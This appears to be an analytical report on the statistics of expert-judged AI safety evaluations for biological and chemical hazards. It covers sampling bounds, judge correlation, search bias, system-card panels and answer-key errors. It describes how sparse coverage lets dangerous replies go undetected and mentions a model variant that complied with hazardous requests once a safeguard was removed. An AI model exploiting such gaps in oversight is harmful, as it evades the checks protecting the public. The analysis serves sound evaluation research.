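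Six tests can cover every pair of settings for at most ten yes/no factors. In general, m tests can do this for up to C(m − 1, ⌊m/2⌋ − 1) factors, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌊m/2⌋ is half of m, rounded down. Twelve tests are enough for 462 factors. Covering every triple of settings for ten factors takes 13 tests, according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute.

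The saving is smaller for the 240 cells, because there are only three factors and each has many options. Eight hazard areas and six kinds of help make 48 pairs, so covering all pairs takes at least 48 cells. Exactly 48 is enough, with six in each area, and would use 40% of the specialists' answers. But each pair of area and help would appear with only one of the five ways of asking. If the only dangerous reply is the one to a self-described technician asking about virus culture, a randomly arranged array has a one-in-five chance of including it. Covering all triples would require judging all 240 cells.

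### How many factors a failure involves

Covering arrays are useful if most failures depend on few factors, which seems to be true of ordinary software. In a NASA application that NIST studied, one setting was enough to trigger 67% of failures, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. Results were similar for medical devices, a web browser and a web server, and no failure needed more than six settings. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six such studies, one of which used deliberately planted errors, and calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Our Research Program* later gave the same maximum across thousands of failure reports.

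Even in ordinary software, testing all pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. Testers also need to know the correct result of each test, which the NIST guide describes as a more glaring problem than generating the tests. The assessors have the same problem because they have too few specialists to determine the correct answers.

A conventional program often fails because a few conditions, such as pressure below 10 and volume above 300, cause it to run faulty code. A neural network has no such explicit conditions, so AI failures might not follow this pattern.

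Wan and Wang (2026) tested this in *M3-Test* with four AI models that answer questions about pictures. They altered each picture in 20 ways, such as blurring it slightly or heavily, and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, then tried all 400 combinations on each of 1,500 questions. Two versions of the Qwen model answered many questions correctly both in the original form and after each alteration on its own. They got between 26% and 29% of these questions wrong under at least one combination, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. When the older version failed on a question, it did so under only about seven of the 400 combinations on average.

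The researchers then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations per question. The table gives the share of affected questions that each method found.

| Method | Older Qwen model | Newer Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for all pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that had most often caused failures in other models | 80% | 80% |

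The covering arrays treated the kind and strength of each alteration as separate factors, four in all. They did only somewhat better than chance, because many failures occurred only with a particular combination of all four. The best method used results from other AI models, so a team could use its records from earlier assessments to choose questions for the next system. But the results used here covered all 400 combinations, which was possible only because a program graded most of the answers. The models were also small by current standards.

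*TestifAI* gives a more favourable result for averages. It tests a model on one or two alterations at a time and uses the results to predict how often the model will be right under three or four. On five image and language tasks, the predicted overall average was off by less than 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model. This is consistent with Wan and Wang's result, because a model's average accuracy can be predictable even when nobody can tell which inputs will fail.

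Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, studied which words or image patches in a single input jointly affect a model's output. When a large group mattered, the groups formed by removing one member also mattered over 80% of the time on the two tasks where they measured this. If hazards behaved the same way, the pairs within a dangerous combination of three factors would usually have some effect too. But the researchers measured a continuous score, which can register small effects. A judge who only says "safe" or "dangerous" cannot report that a reply is nearly dangerous, so assessors who want to detect these smaller effects should ask for graded ratings. The two tasks also used small models and were unrelated to safety.

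*RACC* (2026) proposes judging a safety test suite partly by how many pairs of safety-related concepts it activates inside a language model.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the assessors use the plan that covers 90 cells, 30 of them judged twice. The specialists find no dangerous reply in the 90 cells, but nobody has judged the other 150.

Without further assumptions, any of those 150 cells could be dangerous. If n of N cells have answers and k of these are dangerous, the dangerous share of the table lies between

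k/N and (k + N − n)/N,

provided that the judges are right. Here that is between 0 and 150/240, or 62.5%. These worst-case bounds hold however the assessors chose the cells.

Logical links between questions can narrow the bounds. Suppose the assessors are sure that whenever the system gives dangerous help in reply to a plain question, it also gives that help to someone who claims a professional need. Then a safe reply to the professional implies a safe reply to the plain question. If such links settled 30 of the blank cells as safe, the upper bound would fall to 50%. A system that behaves oddly could break the rule, so the assessors should check the rule on some cells where they have both answers.

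Random sampling allows a much stronger conclusion. If a share p of cells is dangerous, the chance that n random cells are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is called the rule of three. For 90 cells, it and the full formula both give about 3%. For a single hazard area with 11 judged cells, the full formula gives 24% and the rule of three gives 27%, so the approximation is poor for small samples.

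These formulas treat the table as endless, which makes the limits slightly too high. An exact calculation uses the chance that a sample of n cells misses all h dangerous ones,

C(N − h, n) / C(N, n),

and finds the largest h for which this is at least 5%. Wan and Wang use the same expression to work out how often random testing would find a failure.

| Upper limit on the dangerous share | Whole table, 90 of 240 judged | One area, 11 of 30 judged |
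|---|---|---|
| No assumption about blank cells | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Random sample, simple formula | 3.3% | 23.8% |
| Random sample, exact | 2.5% (6 cells) | 16.7% (5 cells) |

Each area's limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the eight is too low could be as high as 40%. To be 95% confident in all eight at once, the assessors would have to raise the simple limit for each area from 24% to 37%.

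Even with the most favourable figure for the whole table, six cells could be dangerous. If only one were, the specialists would have to judge 228 of the 240 cells, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The limits also depend on how the cells were chosen and on how well the specialists judge them. If dangerous cells were half as likely as safe ones to get an answer, the 3.3% limit would rise to about 6%, and if they were a tenth as likely, it would rise to about 25%. If specialists recognise only 80% of dangerous replies, the limit for a truly random sample is 3.3/0.8, or about 4%.

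### Many answers from one judge

The limits so far also ignore the clustering of answers by judge. A virologist who has never heard of a certain technique, for example, will overlook it in every reply that mentions it. If each judge gives m answers and the correlation between any two errors by the same judge is ρ, then n answers in total are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 answers per judge, the earlier correlation of 0.1 made the 120 answers worth about 41. At 0.3, they are worth 120/6.7, or about 18. A clean result from 18 independent answers would give an upper limit of about 15% instead of 3%. This is only a rough guide, because the formula describes the precision of an average and was not designed for a search that finds nothing.

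The six specialists can never provide more information than 6/0.3 = 20 independent answers would, however many answers they give. If 12 competent judges gave ten answers each, the same 120 answers would provide as much information as 32 independent ones.

Specialists may also share blind spots, since people in a small field often have the same teachers and read the same journals. If errors by different judges have a correlation of 0.1 as well, the 120 answers carry only about as much information as seven independent ones.

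When every answer is "safe", the assessors can't estimate these correlations because there are no visible errors to compare. They would need seed questions with known answers.

### Searching for failures

So far, the favourable limits have required random sampling, but people who test AI systems often follow up whatever looks suspicious instead. This is a good way to find failures, but the share of tests that fail is then a poor estimate of how common failures are.

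Suppose 12 of the 240 cells, or 5%, are dangerous, and all 12 are in the virus area. The assessors first have specialists judge five random cells in each area. On average, two of the five virus cells are dangerous, so the assessors have 20 more virus cells judged and find eight more dangerous ones. They have now found ten dangerous cells among the 60 judged, which looks like a failure rate of 17%.

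In this case, the specialists can correct the distortion. They found danger in 10 of 25 virus cells, or 40%, and in none of the 35 cells elsewhere. Weighting the eight areas equally gives 40%/8 = 5%, the correct rate. But if they had chosen the most suspicious virus replies instead of judging random ones, nobody would know what weights to use.

A statistical model can go wrong in the same way. Singh and colleagues note that gaps left by a search are missing at random if the choice of each question depends only on answers already on record. Even so, Marformer's training method can learn the wrong relationship from such data. In an example adapted from theirs, a plain request and its disguised version are both safe in 40% of cases and both dangerous in 40%, and each of the two mixed results occurs in 10%. The plain request is therefore safe in 80% of the cases where the disguised one is safe.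 Suppose the assessors always judge the plain request, but judge the disguised one 90% of the time if the plain one was dangerous and only 10% of the time if it was safe. Among the pairs they have fully judged, the plain request is safe in only 31% of the cases where the disguised one is safe.

A skilled search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because it is better evidence than the same number of random tests only if the searcher looked in the right places. In Wan and Wang's study, using every alteration at full strength missed some failures, even though it seemed the harshest test. Of the questions that passed all 25 such combinations, 11% to 14% for the two Qwen models failed under some other combination, and many of these failures were at nearly full strength.

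The assessors can split the budget between random cells and a search, and keep the two kinds of evidence apart. For example, they could use 60 answers on random cells and 60 on the cells where they most expect trouble. If all 60 random cells are safe, the simple formula gives an upper limit of about 5%, compared with 2.5% for 120 safe random cells. The assessors add any dangerous replies found in the search to the list of things to fix, but they estimate how common such replies are from the random cells alone.

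## Safety evaluations that rest on few specialists

In the biological and chemical evaluations that AI developers publish, specialists mostly look for danger where they expect to find it. Developers report the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests that informed its release. Some cards give enough detail to work out how many people contributed to a verdict.

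### Expert panels in recent system cards

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. More than a dozen specialists worked on biology, including virologists, immunologists and synthetic biologists, and two worked on chemistry. They rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

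Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could greatly help a capable team develop new weapons. It would have counted the ratings as a meaningful signal of this if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4. The biology result is fairly informative, because if 13 independent experts all rate a model below 4, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar experts who would give it a 4 is 21%. With two experts, the limit is 78%, and it takes eight experts to bring it below a third.

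The two chemists could not have triggered the rule on their own, even if both had given a 4. Anthropic could still have acted on their ratings, since the rule describes a signal and not an automatic decision. But if a danger had been confined to chemistry, someone would have had to decide to act on it even though the rule had not been triggered.

A score of 4 is also hard to award, because the judge has to recognise an insight that few experts could provide. A competent specialist who is not one of those few might take it for a mistake. This may be uncommon, since recognising a good idea is usually easier than having it, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

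For Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, three chemistry experts each rated scenarios they had developed with the model. Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it a 0, which means it was no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search. The third expert may have been more severe, picked a harder scenario or been worse at getting answers out of an AI system. We can't determine which from three ratings with no scenarios in common.

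The three experts could read and rate each other's sessions, which would take only six more ratings and no new sessions. The overlapping ratings would show whether the third session or the third expert was the exception.

The table shows what the two cards report about the people who judged each exercise.

| Exercise | Judges | Items judged | Two judges on any item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, red teaming | More than 12 in biology, 2 in chemistry | Scenarios explored with the model | Not reported |
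| Mythos Preview, plans by biologists with AI | "Multiple" outside experts | 10 plans | Yes, agreement not reported |
| Mythos Preview, laboratory protocols | Not reported | 33 protocols | Not reported |
| Mythos 5.1, red teaming | 3 in chemistry, number in biology not stated in the text | Each expert's own scenarios | Apparently not |
| Mythos 5.1, team exercise | The same graders for every team, number not reported | 5 plans | Yes, agreement not reported |

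The team exercise has the better design, because the same graders scored every team. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, planned a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and Anthropic concludes that the teams without experts largely overcame their lack of expertise.

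Five teams are too few to support that. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the two expert teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in ten. No ranking of the teams could therefore have shown a significant advantage for experts at the usual 5% level, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that they have none.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from Anthropic's next card, published in November. This time there were two scenarios with 16 participants each, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Nobody tried to reproduce them that way, but Anthropic could check the estimate by timing a few teams on the same task without AI.

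Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it and doubts this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Google published less about Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the Gemini report described several tests without giving their results, and adds that Anthropic's much longer card sometimes did the same. Without the results, readers can't tell whether a test showed no problem or was inconclusive.

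### Tests that experts write in advance

Experts can also write questions once, so that a program can grade every later model. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) describes one such test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols they had used, and 12 other experts took the test to provide a human baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science model, still lists it among eight biological and chemical tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows which biological tests inform its two danger thresholds and which are only informational.

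*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a test that OpenAI built from 21 unpublished experimental results supplied by seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The experimental results determine the correct answers, so it doesn't matter how strictly the academics would grade.

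With only 21 results, the score is imprecise. If a model got 15 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from 48% to 89%. The interval would be wider if results from the same laboratory tend to be easy or hard together. OpenAI calls the test exploratory. Unpublished results like these would also make good seed questions for human judges, because the judges could not look up the answers.

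More information has been published about the experts behind three larger tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, collected from dozens of virologists. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses criteria written by physicians to grade an AI system's replies in medical conversations. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains very hard questions from academics in many fields.

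| | Virology Capabilities Test | HealthBench | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Dozens of virologists | 262 physicians in 26 specialties | Nearly 1,000 people |
| Size | 322 questions | 5,000 conversations, 48,562 criteria | 2,500 questions |
| Evidence about the judges | Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own areas | Physicians agreed with each other roughly 55% to 75% of the time | Experts disputed about 15% of answers in an audit |

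The virologists averaged only 22.1%, on a test with strict scoring. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the right ones. Someone with an independent 74% chance of judging each statement correctly would get only about 22% of five-statement questions right. A low score could also mean that the official answer is wrong or that good virologists disagree about it. The average does not distinguish these possibilities, and Anthropic uses it as the benchmark a model must reach to count as notable.

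Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, far enough above the benchmark that a few bad questions would make no difference, though they could affect comparisons between models. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers such differences too small to mean anything. OpenAI has also revised published results. The change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects the model's HealthBench scores 19 days after release because of a misconfiguration.

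The physicians' agreement rate limits what HealthBench can show. If two physicians agree on a yes-or-no criterion 65% of the time, when two coin tosses would match 50% of the time, one physician's verdict is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. Much of this disagreement cancels out in an average over thousands of criteria, but not when judging a single reply about a single hazard.

### Mistakes in the answer key

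Humanity's Last Exam shows that errors can survive expert review. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, re-examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the official answers conflicted directly with published research. The exam's organisers separately reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health, and put expert disagreement at about 18%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but even 18% is high for a test that specialists wrote and other specialists checked.

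FutureHouse blames part of the problem on the review process, which did not require reviewers to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

The organisers' selection method made this worse. They kept questions that leading AI models got wrong, and a model will usually be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is mistaken. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong official answers, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

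The same problem arises in safety tests whenever their designers discard easy questions. The remedy is to have a second specialist answer the remaining questions without seeing the answer key. This takes less work than it seems, because the specialist only has to answer the questions left after filtering.

Automatic grading can fail in similar ways. Anthropic warns that the scoring for one of its biological design tests may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work, and it plans to drop the test.

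The same model can also respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so a specialist's verdict may describe a reply that users no longer get. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks which of 542 prompts AI models refuse over repeated tests. The prompts were written by experts with doctorates and sorted into three levels of risk. In these tests, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026.

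### Does AI help people do laboratory work?

Controlled studies test more directly whether people with AI can do things that people without it cannot. The largest laboratory trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of standard virology tasks with AI or with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series, and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

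This falls well short of showing that AI makes no difference, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better. The researchers would have needed about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%.

The individual tasks were more informative because more people finished them. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model suggested that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval includes both a moderate reduction in the success rate and a very large increase.

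AI's benefit to novices is much clearer on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies may differ because hands-on work requires skill that reading does not supply, or because they used different models and tasks. This gap means that a specialist who rates a written plan is judging something quite far from the outcome that matters.

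Laboratory trials need few expert graders, because whether cells grow in a dish depends little on opinion. Written plans need more graders, and the developers' own trials ask small groups to write such plans. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, then counted the errors that would ruin it, out of a possible 18. Twelve people using the model averaged 4.3 such errors, significantly fewer than six people with only the internet. The threshold for concern was 1.8 errors.

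Ten people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, while an earlier group of ten with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model probably did not make people perform worse. The earlier group had four days instead of three, and a few weak participants can move the average of a group of ten by a point. The drop from 6.6 errors with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview is larger than that, but part of it could still have causes other than the model.

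Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, obtained a reliable answer key by asking trained biologists to predict the consequences of a new biological hazard shortly before an expert report on it appeared. The ten who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not significantly more accurate than those who used web search. But even with ten people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. If the groups have equal spread, an effect of that size means the average person with AI would outperform about 90% of those without it.

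### The case for targeted coverage

Nobody disputes that coverage is low. The disagreement is over whether it matters.

Anthropic points out that the catastrophic harms it worries about most require many difficult steps, each of which can fail. If a model can't help with one essential step, its answers about the others matter much less. This supports accepting low coverage, because a specialist who knows where past efforts failed can go straight to that step, while most of a random sample would fall on cells that could never decide the question.

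Some answers also matter little because they would not change what the developer does. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 stays below its threshold for novel weapons, yet gave it the same expanded restrictions on biological research as Mythos 5. With those restrictions in place, a wrong conclusion would have done less damage than it would for a model released without them. For models that do not advance the state of the art, Anthropic says it may skip expensive exercises such as trials with human participants, because they are unlikely to change the assessment.

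The bottleneck argument is valid, but it depends on a step being essential. A step is essential only if every route to the harm passes through it, and someone has to consider all the routes to know that. If there are ten routes and the panel has found the obstacle on seven, its verdict covers only those seven. An AI system might also make practical a route that specialists had long dismissed, and their experience would then lead them to discount it.

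### The case against

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's verdict on the model but objects to how little evidence supports it. The review estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks before release, although Anthropic gave outsiders access to the model to assess other risks. The reviewers think this level of testing will probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

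More experts would help only if they make different mistakes. If any two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they trained in the same few laboratories, then 13 experts provide about as much information as three independent ones. The upper limit of 21% for biology would then rise to roughly 65%. Nobody knows the correlation, since the cards contain almost no items that several named experts rated separately.

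Risks that span several fields are harder still to evaluate. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that the model helps users most in the fields they know least about. One of them cautioned that this may be partly an illusion, because people find it hard to spot errors outside their own field. If the experts are right, the model is most useful in the areas where each judge is least competent to rate it. If they are mistaken, their ratings in those areas are too high, and a panel could raise false alarms.

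The Mythos 5.1 card partly supports the second reading. Errors got through more often when the user did not know how to challenge the model. Some were off by a factor of ten or more, and others misrepresented what a cited paper had found. A virologist might well accept such errors in a passage on engineering.

Outside testers sometimes find problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes an early variant of the model that, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused a set of hazardous biological requests that earlier models had refused. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so users were not exposed. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report. The case shows that a second team can add information quickly, but it provides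 little evidence about judgments that need rare expertise, because anyone can test this safeguard by sending requests.

On present evidence, a "no concern" verdict from such a panel deserves some weight for the routes the panel examined and very little for combinations of fields that no member understands. This assessment depends on guesses about how experts err, which developers could replace with measurements.

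### Experiments that could settle it

The simplest test is to judge some cells that the specialists would have skipped. Suppose specialists choose the 30 most worrying of the 240 cells and find nine dangerous replies. Other judges then examine a random 30 of the remaining 210. If two of these are dangerous, about 14 of the 210 probably are, which is more than the specialists found. If none is, targeting looks better, but as many as 18 dangerous cells could remain at 95% confidence, so it takes many more random checks to show that low coverage is adequate than to show that it isn't.

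Two teams can also search separately and use the overlap in what they find to estimate the total. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many reappear in a second catch. If one team finds 12 dangerous replies, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, of which the teams have found 14. If only 2 are the same, the estimate is 60, of which they have found 20.

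The calculation assumes that the teams search independently. If they share blind spots, they will find and miss the same things, and the estimate will be too low. A small overlap is therefore strong evidence that targeting misses a lot, while a large one proves little unless the teams have different backgrounds. So the second team should come from another country, discipline or kind of employer.

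Evaluators can measure blind spots directly by planting replies they already know to be dangerous or harmless. Some of the dangerous replies should fall within a single field, and others should be dangerous only because they combine fields. If specialists catch 90% of the first kind and 40% of the second, the worry about gaps between fields is justified. Evaluators can also count how many planted replies two specialists both miss, as they would for two automated raters. Using harmless stand-ins, such as a flawed plan for an industrial process, avoids creating dangerous material, but the results may not carry over to real dangers.

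### Reporting standards

Developers could publish much of the missing information now. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. It covers what a test measures and why that is relevant to a threat, how evaluators built and graded it, how they ran the model, how the model and any human baseline performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. For human grading, it includes who the graders were, how they worked and how well they agreed. It also includes what result would have led to a different conclusion, which Mowshowitz wanted to know about Mythos 5.2.

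Under such a standard, Anthropic would have to report several details marked "not reported" in the table of its exercises. But the criteria apply mainly to individual tests. A developer could report every test perfectly and still have no test for a whole area, and readers would have to notice the gap themselves.

A short coverage table would fill this gap. Here is how one might look for three of the eight hazard areas in the example, with invented results:

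| | Toxins | Viruses | Power grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the question space | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Competent judges | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cells assigned at random | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Cells the specialists chose | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Cells judged at least once | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Cells judged twice | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Agreement on those | 7 of 8 | 3 of 6 | – |
| Cells read but left unrated | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cells nobody saw | 18 | 18 | 20 |

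If every final rating were "safe", the three areas would look the same in a one-line summary. The table would show that the two virologists disagreed about half of the cells they shared and left two others unrated, and that nobody could check the only power-grid specialist's ratings. Readers would also know to exclude the six hand-picked virus cells from any estimate of how common danger is.

When judges share only a few cells, their agreement rate is imprecise. Agreement on 7 of 8 cells has a 95% interval from 47% to nearly 100%, while agreement on 27 of 30 has one from 73% to 98%. About 30 shared cells across the whole assessment, as in the 90-cell plan, would be a reasonable minimum. Some of these should need knowledge of two fields and be rated by a judge from each. The table should also list the date and version of the model, since replies change.

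An attacker would learn far less from counts of cells and judges than from the replies themselves, so even a developer that withholds sensitive results could usually publish the counts. If a breakdown by area would point to a weakness, the developer could publish only the totals and show the full table to an outside assessor.

A more serious problem is that the developer chooses the cells. Merging 30 narrow questions into three broad ones would raise coverage from 33% to 100% without any new answers. Open-ended red teaming has no fixed list of cells, so its organisers would have to sort the sessions into categories afterwards and could choose categories that make coverage look better. Publishing the list of cells before testing begins would prevent most of this, if someone outside the company has checked it for missing areas.
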